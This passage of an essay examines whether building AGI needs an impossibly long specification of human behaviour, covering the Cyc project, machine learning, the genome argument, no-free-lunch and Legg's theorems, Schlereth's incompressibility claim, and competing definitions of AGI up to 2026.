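Cyc stores its knowledge as assertions in a formal language based on logic. Some are about particular things, such as "Socrates is a human". Others are general rules with a variable, such as "if X is a human, then X is mortal". The program can deduce from these two that Socrates is mortal. Most of the general knowledge is too obvious to appear in print. Lenat's examples include the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter while half a table is not a table.

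Cyc's builders used general rules to keep the number of assertions down. The system covered about a thousand occupations, so stating separately that surgeons are rarely masons, that doctors are rarely plumbers, and so on for every ordered pair would have taken about a million assertions. Instead, they used one rule, that people in one occupation are rarely in another unless one is a special case of the other, and about a thousand assertions for the special cases, such as that surgeons are doctors. Lenat therefore called the exact number of assertions a "red herring", and the same caution applies to the totals by which people judge Cyc.

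Nearly every common-sense assertion has exceptions. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except in the dark or during heart surgery. Cyc treats such an assertion as true by default and attaches it to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions, such as that there is enough light and that everyone is healthy. There are contexts for weddings, camping trips and vampire stories. When Cyc uses an assertion in a different context, it has to carry over any assumptions the two contexts don't share. If assertions conflict, it compares the arguments for and against a conclusion. Cyc's builders stopped attaching numerical probabilities to most assertions because dozens of people were making up figures to several decimal places.

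Contexts were also Cyc's answer to the question of relevance. When reasoning about a wedding, the program can use its facts about weddings and ignore those about camping. But something has to choose the context, and Dreyfus expected the trouble to start there. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 contexts, and a trained specialist could need several minutes to find the right one for a new piece of knowledge. Reasoning was also slow, and the team had to write the shortcuts by hand. They wrote over 1,100 separate reasoning modules, each fast at a particular kind of problem, and in 2010 they switched off the most general one because the system ran faster without it. As early as 1995 Lenat had accepted that Cyc would miss some conclusions that followed from its knowledge, a compromise much like the one McDermott had recommended.

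### What Cyc could do

Cyc's 1995 prototypes could find photographs from their captions and spot errors in databases, such as records of employees hired before they were born. Between 2007 and 2010 the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to answer researchers' questions about heart surgery patients. Users typed a phrase in restricted English and chose among the meanings that Cyc suggested. Lenat later said that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer these questions were in the system before the project began. If so, Cyc's general knowledge was useful for a specialised task, but no outsider has checked the figure.

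Cyc could also go wrong because a single assertion was missing. At one point it inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone had melted it. Its builders had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but had not thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape. A missing assertion is easy to add once the mistake is found, but it is hard to know in advance which obvious facts have been left out.

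Cyc never reached the learning stage. In 2006 an automatic system for translating English into Cyc's language was right about half the time. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for commercial use. But in 2023 people were still checking each new general assertion by hand. Cyc's commercial work looked much like that of other companies that build specialised databases and expert systems.

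Lenat's company published few details about Cyc, which made it hard for outsiders to assess. In 2015 the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour giving machines explicit knowledge, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. Liu says this secrecy made matters worse and finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence.

Cyc's makers never accepted that the idea was mistaken. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) claim that Cyc can reason in a very expressive logic in real time, and that users can check each step of its reasoning and the source of each piece of knowledge. Because language models produce plausible text that may be false, Lenat and Marcus propose combining them with Cyc. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus doesn't expect anyone to use Cyc as a ready-made replacement for language models, but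 insists that getting machines to represent common sense "still must be done". In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but concludes that logic alone was the wrong framework. Wolfram has spent decades building a rival way to represent knowledge, and he admits that he never managed to use Cyc.

### Too large, or the wrong method?

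By the project's own figures, a government or a large company could pay to bring Cyc to Lenat's target of 100 million assertions. Cyc has reached 30 million in forty years, and its staff produced on average about 15,000 per person-year, at under $7 each. At that rate, the remaining 70 million would take about 4,700 more person-years and $470 million. Cyc's history therefore doesn't show that the specification is too large.

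Nobody knows whether 100 million is the right number. Lenat first expected learning to take off at about a million assertions, and later at 10 million. In 2015, with 15 million, he thought Cyc was 95 per cent of the way there, but at 30 million learning still hadn't taken off. Cyc's record fits two explanations equally well. The number needed may be far higher, or much of what people know may not take the form of statements, in which case adding more would never be enough.

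Work outside Cyc helps to separate them. In 1995 Lenat wrote that statistics could not settle what "they" refers to in the sentence about the police. Language models trained on large amounts of text now do this routinely, without anyone writing a rule about demonstrators. A computer can therefore hold enough knowledge to read such sentences, and its builders do not have to state that knowledge themselves. For at least this part of common sense, the obstacle was writing the knowledge by hand. The computer scientist Rich Sutton later drew the same general lesson from the history of AI.

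Reading a sentence correctly is a much smaller achievement than behaving acceptably in every situation a person may meet, so this doesn't prove that the whole specification can be achieved. Lenat didn't set out to write the whole specification either. He had no interest in copying people's reaction times or slips of the tongue, though he did want Cyc to hold ordinary beliefs that experts reject, such as that a banana is not a berry, because a machine needs them to understand what people say. Cyc is strong evidence that a few dozen people writing logical statements for forty years can't produce general intelligence. But the project measured only how quickly people can write down what they already know, so it is weak evidence about how long the shortest specification of human behaviour would be.

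## Whether learning removes the need for a specification, 1990s to 2026

In machine learning, unlike in Cyc, people write a fairly short program and collect examples, and the program derives the long description from the examples. Turing had proposed something like this with his child machine, but machine learning became the usual way to build AI only from the 1990s, as computers got faster and digital text, speech and pictures became plentiful.

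A language model, for example, is a very large formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The training program gives it a piece of text, such as "the cat sat on the", and the formula assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the text continues with "mat", the program calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have made "mat" more probable, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. It repeats this for billions or trillions of words. The final values of the parameters are the description, produced without anyone writing rules about particular words.

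In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that AI researchers had been making the same mistake for seventy years by building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but simpler methods that used more computing power eventually did better. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, some entrants built in what they knew about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to entrants using statistical methods that did much more computation.

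Sutton agreed with the critics that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", but concluded that researchers should stop trying to write them down and build only the methods that can find them. He didn't claim that builders can leave out everything, and mentioned that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in a picture. Convolution builds in the human assumption that an object, such as a cat, is the same thing wherever it appears in the picture, so the network doesn't have to learn it separately for each position.

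### How much people still have to write

In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *nanochat*, the complete code for training and running a small chatbot. It has 333,989 characters in 8,304 lines, about the length of a short novel. He used it to train a model with 1.9 billion parameters, which take up 3.8 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 11,000 times as much as the code. The cheapest version, which costs about $100 to train, has around 561 million parameters according to Willison (2025). To train a bigger one, a user changes a few settings, mainly the number of layers, and downloads more text. The learned description can therefore become several times longer while the code hardly changes.

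The character count excludes the general-purpose software the code relies on. But in February 2026 Karpathy also published MicroGPT, a single file of about 200 lines that trains and runs a tiny language model using only three standard Python modules. *microgpt demystifying llms* quotes his description: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency."

Leading models are far larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, all of which the company published in July 2026. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, about four million times the size of Karpathy's chatbot code. Moonshot's training code is surely longer than his, but even code a hundred times as long as his would be about 1/40,000 the size of the model.

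The program is useless without its examples, so this comparison doesn't show that the model has a short description. The 1.9-billion-parameter chatbot learned from 38 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is about 180 billion characters, using the rule of thumb in Karpathy's instructions of 4.8 characters per token. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, trained its V4-Pro model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 32 trillion tokens. The amount of training text matters a great deal. Karpathy compares talking to his $100 model to talking to a kindergartener, and says that even the larger one makes many mistakes.

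Writing is a kind of behaviour, so most of this text records things people did. The second step of the complexity argument, that builders need a specification of human behaviour, is therefore still partly true. Builders need the information, but they don't have to work it out or organise it. Millions of people have already supplied much of it by writing arguments, complaints and instructions. Behaviour that people never record is harder to capture this way.

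### The genome as a short description

A newborn child also starts from a fairly short description. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of one of four kinds. Two bits can record each pair, so the whole genome takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

A list of the brain's connections would be much longer than the genome. A common estimate is that the brain has 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 binary digits, so listing the target of every synapse would take about 3.7 × 10^15 digits, or 460 terabytes, which is about 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genome therefore can't contain the list, only rules for growing a brain. The body applies these rules over and over, and chance and experience settle the rest.

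Von Neumann suspected that the simplest description of visual analogy might be the wiring of the visual brain. The genome describes how to grow that wiring and is much shorter than a description of the wiring itself, although a child also needs years of looking at things. Von Neumann could not have made this comparison in 1948, because nobody yet knew how DNA stores information.

In August 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the genome to argue that the brain's design is manageable. He estimated that removing repetition would reduce the genome to about 50 million bytes, and that about half of this, or 25 million bytes, concerned the brain. He equated that to about a million lines of code.

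PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, replied in a blog post, *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He objected that the genome is more like data than a program. A brain develops through interactions among proteins, cells and their surroundings, which can't be predicted from the sequence alone. Deriving a brain from the sequence would require knowing how each protein folds and how it affects all the others in each type of cell. Kurzweil answered within days that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He expected researchers to study the brain directly, and had mentioned the genome only to show that the amount of design information was limited.

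The two men were largely arguing about different measures. Kurzweil was describing program length, which always depends on the machine that runs the program. MicroGPT's 200 lines do nothing without a Python interpreter. The genome's equivalent of an interpreter is a living egg cell in a womb, so a fair estimate would have to add the length of a program that simulates both. Nobody knows how long that program would be. It may be fairly short, since the laws of chemistry are short and eggs that differ in countless molecular details all develop working brains. Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes is harder to defend. Programs that compress DNA without losing information typically shrink it by only about a fifth, so his figure would require discarding most of the genome as irrelevant.

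Myers was right that a short description can be useless to an engineer. No existing computer could simulate a growing embryo molecule by molecule, and reading the genome doesn't reveal a simpler program that would do the same job. The genome is good evidence that a brain has a much shorter description than its wiring diagram, but not that anyone can find a usable one.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used the same arithmetic in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), but to argue that AI researchers overestimate how much animals learn. A spider can hunt as soon as it hatches, and a colt walks within hours of birth. The genome of a worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses could list every connection. By the calculation used above, the list needs about 63,000 binary digits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million. The human genome is too small to hold such a list for the human brain,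 so Zador thinks it encodes general wiring rules that make the right things easy to learn. On his account, much of the learning happened through evolution over hundreds of millions of years, and a child only has to learn the rest.

If Zador is right, Turing was too optimistic to hope that a child's mind would have "rather little mechanism". The starting program could be hundreds of megabytes long, and evolution needed an enormous search to find it. But engineers don't have to repeat that search if they can make up for a poor starting point with more examples. Language models seem to work this way. They begin with random parameters, and DeepSeek's training data of 32 trillion tokens is about 300,000 times the 100 million or so words a child might hear by age twelve.

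### No free lunch

A learner can fill in cases it hasn't seen only if they are related to cases it has seen, however much it starts with. The arbitrary yes-or-no table for strings of 20 binary digits had about a million entries. For strings of 300 digits, which is less than forty characters of ordinary text, it would have about 2 × 10^90 entries, more than the number of atoms in the universe. If the entries are unrelated, seeing a billion of them gives a learner no information about the next.

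In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert and others turned this into the no-free-lunch theorems. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits, and so 2^8, or 256, possible tables that give each string a yes-or-no answer. A learner that has seen the answers for seven strings must guess the eighth. Exactly two of the 256 tables match the answers it has seen, and they differ on the remaining string, so any guess is right for only one of them. This is true whichever seven answers the learner saw. Every learner therefore gets exactly half of the unseen cases right, averaged over all possible tables.

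To do better, a learner has to assume something in advance, which is called its inductive bias. Suppose it assumes that the answer for a 20-digit string depends on just one of the digits. There are only 40 such rules, two for each digit. Each random example eliminates about half of the wrong ones, so if the assumption is true, ten examples leave only the correct rule at least 96 per cent of the time. The learner can then fill in more than a million entries it has never seen. But if the answer actually depends on whether two of the digits match, no rule on its list does better than chance. For the same reason, it isn't enough that a large network can represent almost any pattern, because it also has to pick the right one from a limited number of examples.

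The theorems rule out a learner that works on every conceivable problem, but they leave open whether real problems share some structure that a learner could assume. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* by using trained networks to compress data. Suppose you want to send someone a million yes-or-no labels for items they already have. You could send a million binary digits, or you could send a network that predicts the labels, plus the corrections it needs. If the network gives each correct label a probability of 90 per cent, the corrections take about 152,000 digits. If the network can be compressed to 100,000 digits, the total is about a quarter of the original. Fewer than one in 2^700,000 random sets of labels could be shortened that much.

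They found large savings of this kind for photographs sorted by subject and for most of the tables they tested. Networks designed for photographs were also biased towards correct labels over random ones, even when given rearranged tables of flight delays and advert clicks. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences that a short formula could generate, and untrained networks of the same design also favoured these sequences. Real data therefore tends to be simple in a way that matches the built-in biases of common networks.

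Sorting photographs is very different from behaving sensibly in social situations, but there is also evidence about language, which people use all day. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. From their success he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter, compared with 4.75 bits for a random choice among 26 letters and a space. Written English is therefore far more regular than random text, and a learner can use that regularity.

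The theorems apply to any learner, including a child. If they ruled out human-level learning in machines, they would also rule it out in people.

### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

The no-free-lunch theorems average over every possible problem, most of which have no pattern. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved that no simple program can learn even all the problems that have a fairly simple pattern.

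Legg's predictor reads a sequence of binary digits one at a time and guesses the next digit each time. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gives it unlimited time, memory and data, and measures complexity by program length. The proof takes any such predictor and builds a sequence to defeat it:

1. Run the predictor, see which digit it expects next, and output the other digit.
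2. Add this digit to the sequence and do the same again, for ever. The predictor is now wrong every time.
3. The program that produces this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, because all it adds is the instruction to output the opposite.
4. So every predictor fails on some sequence that is barely more complex than itself. A predictor that can learn all sequences up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more.

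For example, a predictor that starts with 0 and then always predicts a repeat of the last digit would be wrong about every digit of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Another very short program could predict that sequence perfectly.

The theorem applies only to predictors that must learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity, which nobody needs a machine to do, so it doesn't rule out 200 lines of code learning something as complex as human behaviour. Legg also proved that short predictors can learn some sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, suppose a sequence repeats a block of a million random digits for ever. Any program that produces the sequence has to contain the block, so the sequence has a complexity of about a million. A very short predictor that looks for repeats will still learn it after seeing the block a few times, because it gets the million digits from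 the data. A language model's training program is short for the same reason.

Legg also showed that every sequence requiring a complex predictor takes an extremely large amount of computation to produce. A single short predictor can learn any sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps. At the 300th digit, that limit is about 2 × 10^90 steps. If a person and their surroundings amount to a computation, they are very unlikely to need more steps than that, so human behaviour is probably not one of Legg's hard cases. This is little help to an engineer, though, because Legg's predictor tries every program up to length n and may make an enormous number of mistakes before it finds the right one.

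Another of Legg's results is closer to how people build AI. Above a level of complexity that he put on the order of 1,000, no proof within a given formal system can establish that any particular predictor is powerful enough. He concluded that researchers would have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, so he evidently didn't think his theorems made the project hopeless.

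### Schlereth's claim that human problems are incompressible

If the problems people care about had no structure to exploit, learning would fail on them just as it fails on random tables. Max Schlereth claimed in 2025 that they have none. In *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, a post on the forum Hacker News summarising his paper on the subject, he wrote under the name ICBTheory that "most real-world problems are fundamentally incompressible", especially those involving social meaning and shifting contexts, and that therefore no finite algorithm can learn them.

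To establish this, he would first have to say what he is compressing. "How should I comfort my friend?" has no description length until someone specifies the range of situations, how to encode them and which replies are acceptable. He would then have to show that no program much shorter than the full table of situations and replies produces acceptable replies. A counting argument can't show this, because it proves only that almost all *possible* tables are incompressible, and people's problems aren't a random sample of possible tables.

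A direct proof isn't available either. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any formal system has a fixed limit beyond which it can't prove that a particular string is complex. Goldblum and colleagues write that high complexity is "impossible to verify". To offer statistical evidence instead, Schlereth would have to show that acceptable replies look random however anyone analyses them. If they did, language models would do no better than chance at social questions, and they clearly do much better.

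Even if some behaviour really is incompressible, a machine can sometimes imitate it. The record of a million coin tosses is incompressible, but a one-line program can toss a coin, and nobody could tell its record from that of a real coin. Turing used the same idea when he had a digital computer choose among several plausible values of pi. Much of what is unpredictable in people may be like this, so a machine could match it without predicting it. One reader of Schlereth's post added that if a few problems really are incompressible, a machine could memorise the human solutions.

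In a companion paper, Schlereth (2025) also argues from entropy, the average number of binary digits needed to record an outcome. He claims that entropy becomes infinite in "heavy-tailed" situations, where extreme outcomes are common enough to make the average outcome infinite. On the usual definition of a heavy tail, this is a mistake. Suppose the chance that some quantity is at least k is 1/k, for every positive whole number k. Its average is infinite, but its entropy is only about three binary digits. Infinite averages do make some predictions unreliable, but they don't make the outcomes incompressible. Schlereth has since listed a computer-checked version of his argument. Such a check can confirm that his conclusions follow from his premises, but not that the premises hold for a task such as comforting a friend.

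Most of the readers who disagreed with Schlereth pointed to the human brain, asking how people handle social meaning if no finite algorithm can. This objection is strong for anyone who thinks the brain works by computation, because a brain of limited size is then itself a compressed description of how to handle social meaning. Schlereth replies that people sometimes do something no algorithm can, as when Einstein gave up the idea of absolute time. But he then needs a separate argument that the brain does more than compute. Such an argument would make his claim about compression unnecessary, but without it the claim applies to people as much as to machines.

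He also sets a higher standard than human level. His main theorem concerns a machine that must come close to the best possible answer on every problem in an infinite set. People don't do that, so a machine could fail his test and still match them, whether matching them means behaving as they do or doing their tasks equally well.

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is about the search for a compact description of human behaviour. Human competence doesn't show that a training program could find one from a practical number of examples.

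## Definitions of AGI and what each asks a machine to match, 1997 to 2026

Schlereth's standard for AGI, a near-best answer to every problem in an infinite set, is one of the strictest proposed. Under other definitions, a machine need only be able to do most paid jobs or pass tests that an educated adult would pass. The definitions differ in what someone has to specify and in who decides whether the machine has succeeded, so anyone arguing that AGI needs an impossible specification has to state which definition they are using.

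### Machines that can replace workers, 1997 and 2005

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Gubrud wrote for a nanotechnology conference in 1997. He argued that AGI was one of two technologies that would change warfare far more than the Pentagon expected. He used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. The systems didn't have to be conscious or work the way a brain does.

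To apply this definition, someone has to list the operations, and whoever would otherwise have given the work to a person judges whether the machine can do it. Apart from the condition about complexity and speed, the definition sets a standard based on the tasks a machine can do.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". A machine would pass if it could do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson wanted engineers to build one system that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for each. Much like Turing's child machine, it would start with a modest set of built-in abilities.

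Job descriptions are short because employers count on common sense. A hotel's instructions to a cleaner may cover how to make a bed but not what to do with a passport left under it. Nilsson's test doesn't require anyone to write down what the instructions leave out, since a manager can recognise acceptable work without being able to define it. But the machine still has to know what to do with the passport to do the job "acceptably", so it needs some of the knowledge that Lenat tried to write by hand.

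### A formula for intelligence, 2007

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, left people out of the definition altogether. After collecting some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, they settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

The terms have these meanings:

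- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. A program counts, and so does a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which determines what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
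- K(μ) is the environment's description length in binary digits.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional digit halves it, so an environment with a 10-digit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-digit program has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ is the agent's intelligence.

One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Suppose a correct guess scores 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, which keeps the total at or below 1. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its V is 0.5. An agent that always guesses no heads has a V of 0.25. But if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 per cent of the time, and an agent that learns to guess two heads will do much better than either. The formula adds up results like these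 over infinitely many games.

The weights favour agents that try simple explanations first. They depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. Legg and Hutter point out that an enormously complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The universal intelligence measure does not require anyone to specify human behaviour or list tasks, because its one-line formula defines an infinite set of tasks. However, nobody can calculate the score, since no general procedure can find each task's Kolmogorov complexity, K. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Nobody therefore knows what a person would score, so the formula sets no human level for a machine to reach.

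The formula also leaves open which reference machine runs the programs, and a program's length depends on that machine. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, reports a proof that this choice can distort the measure. Suppose someone designs a reference machine on which a favourite game has a program one digit long, and every other program starts with 20 digits of padding. The favourite game then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together weigh less than one part in a million. An agent's universal intelligence score on that machine would depend almost entirely on its skill at that one game. Legg and Hutter suggested choosing a simple reference machine to avoid this, but someone still has to decide which machine is simple enough.

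### Valuable work and fast learning, 2018 and 2019

OpenAI's Charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Equalling people isn't enough, but a machine can fail at a good deal of the work and still qualify. The Charter doesn't list the work or specify who decides whether a machine meets the definition. If wages measure value, the work that counts also changes as machines improve, because people stop being paid for work that a machine does for almost nothing, as happened with arithmetic, which was once a paid occupation.

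According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft considered a later, cruder version of the economic approach, which would count a system as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit. This criterion has little to do with generality, since a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measuring skill alone, because a developer can make a system reach almost any level of skill at a chosen task by giving it unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, his formula divides the unfamiliarity of the tasks a system masters by the sum of its initial knowledge and its practice. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one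 after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first counts as more intelligent.

Someone applying this definition has to specify the range of tasks, the starting knowledge and the amount of practice. Chollet's own test, ARC, used puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Answers are scored against a key that the system hasn't seen.

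Chollet used the range of human experience as his range of tasks, and acknowledged that this limited the generality he was defining. People do many conceivable tasks badly. For example, they are good at finding a short route through all the towns on a map, but worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest route.

### Percentiles and test batteries, 2023 and 2025

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI in place of a single threshold. Their scheme separates depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" AGI reaches the 99th, and an AGI at the highest level outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT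 as "emerging" AGI, the lowest level.

The scheme compares machines with *skilled* adults, so a machine's translations are judged against those of people who know both languages. No single person would reach the competent level, since nobody is as good as the average translator, the average accountant and the average radiologist. The scheme has no fixed list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues expected researchers to keep adding new ones.

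Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set a more modest standard and listed the abilities to be matched much more precisely. They define an AGI as an AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at using them. To measure this, they took ten groups of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used theory of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each group is worth 10 per cent of the total score. Anyone can give and grade the tests, which include questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete and whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme.

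GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5 from August 2025 scored 57 per cent:

| Ability (10 per cent each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
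| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total depends on how one combines the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 per cent overall but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the total with a range of averages that differ in how much they let strengths make up for weaknesses. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives GPT-5 a total of zero because one of its scores is zero. Companies have since released stronger models, so these scores are out of date.

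This definition is the closest to a human-like standard since Turing's, though it doesn't require human errors or habits. Hendrycks and colleagues want the machine to have the separate abilities that people have, and they give no credit for working around a missing one. A program that can't form lasting memories but keeps a huge file of notes in view scores zero for storage, even if the notes let it do a job that Nilsson would have counted. They object that such workarounds take a lot of computation, and they expect them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If engineers make the notes work well enough, though, the same machine will meet Nilsson's definition but not this one.

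### The definitions of 2026, and a comparison

In 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, writing in *Nature*, started from the definition "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, considers such single-sentence definitions hopeless and replaces them with nine conditions. These include that the system must succeed at most tasks drawn from a stated mix, learn new ones with limited practice, benefit from earlier tasks, cope with small changes and accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. None of the nine conditions mentions people, and many people would fail the last one listed here.

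*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sorts existing definitions into families and grades them. It gives the test-battery approach high marks for naming its comparison group precisely. The table below instead sorts the definitions by whether the machine has to behave as people do or only do tasks as well as they do. It includes Turing's game for contrast.

| Definition | What someone must specify | Who judges | Standard |
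|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game (1950) | The rules of the game | A human interrogator | Human-like |
| Gubrud (1997) | Industrial and military operations | Whoever would otherwise use people | Task |
| Nilsson (2005) | Paid jobs | Whoever decides that work is acceptable | Task |
| Legg and Hutter (2007) | A reference machine | Rewards built into each environment | Task, with no human comparison |
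| OpenAI Charter (2018) | Economically valuable work | Not stated | Task |
| Chollet (2019) | Tasks, starting knowledge and practice | Answers to unseen puzzles | Task, with limits on learning |
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Comparison with skilled adults | Task |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Ten groups of abilities and their weights | Anyone who grades the tests | Task, arranged by human abilities |
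| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Several fields and a level in each | People weighing evidence, as they do with one another | Task |
| Majumdar (2026) | Tasks, their mix, scoring and resources | The scoring rule | Task, with no human comparison |

Only Turing's game requires a machine to behave like a human. The first step of the complexity argument, that the machine must reproduce human behaviour, has therefore never been part of the meaning of "AGI". A critic who uses the term in any of its senses has to defend that step separately, by showing that machines can't do the required tasks without reproducing human behaviour.

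### The dispute in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues argued in a February 2026 comment that current language models already qualify as AGI. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, they rejected perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking and superhuman ability as requirements. No person meets the first two or the last. Chen and colleagues set out three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They concluded that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

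Success at a few impressive tasks is weaker evidence of ability at "almost all" tasks for a machine than for a person. Human abilities tend to go together, so an employer can safely assume that someone with an olympiad medal in mathematics can also remember yesterday's meeting. GPT-5, however, had full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories.

Chen and colleagues' comment also made its own definition of AGI easier to meet by later leaving out physical tasks. It dismissed the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated mainly through text and synthesised speech. In the discussion below *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that some of the cognitive tasks people do involve controlling a body. He also found it odd that Chen and colleagues objected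 to a human comparison when they had defined AGI by what humans can do. Leaving out physical tasks is a reasonable choice, and Morris and colleagues made it too, but it changes which tasks a machine has to match.

The comment also dropped the requirement that a system learn quickly. It replied to critics that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain strength is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of chess skill, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. The two sides could therefore agree on how much text a language model is trained on and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

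*Nature* then published replies, including one by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus. Their main objection is the title of the reply's preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they objected to relying on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Developers can train a system on questions very similar to the test's, and it may then do worse when the setting changes slightly. They also argued that similar outputs can come from different processes. In one study they cite, language models and people often reached the same verdicts on the reliability of news sources, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

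Part of this reply is about performance, and both sides should accept it as relevant, because a model that fails when a question changes slightly can't do the task as well as a person who copes with the change. But the reply cites studies from 2023 to show how little of a typical job AI can do, and these are too old to settle what the models of 2026 can do.

The reply also gives a questionable history of AGI definitions. Gubrud's definition, ten years older than Legg and Hutter's, was already about replacing people in industry and war, yet the reply treats economic definitions as recent attempts to weaken a term that originally meant flexible competence across many environments. Marcus also co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, which the reply cites with approval. That definition relies on graded tests of what a system can do, so it is hard to reconcile with a general rejection of judging intelligence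 by behaviour.

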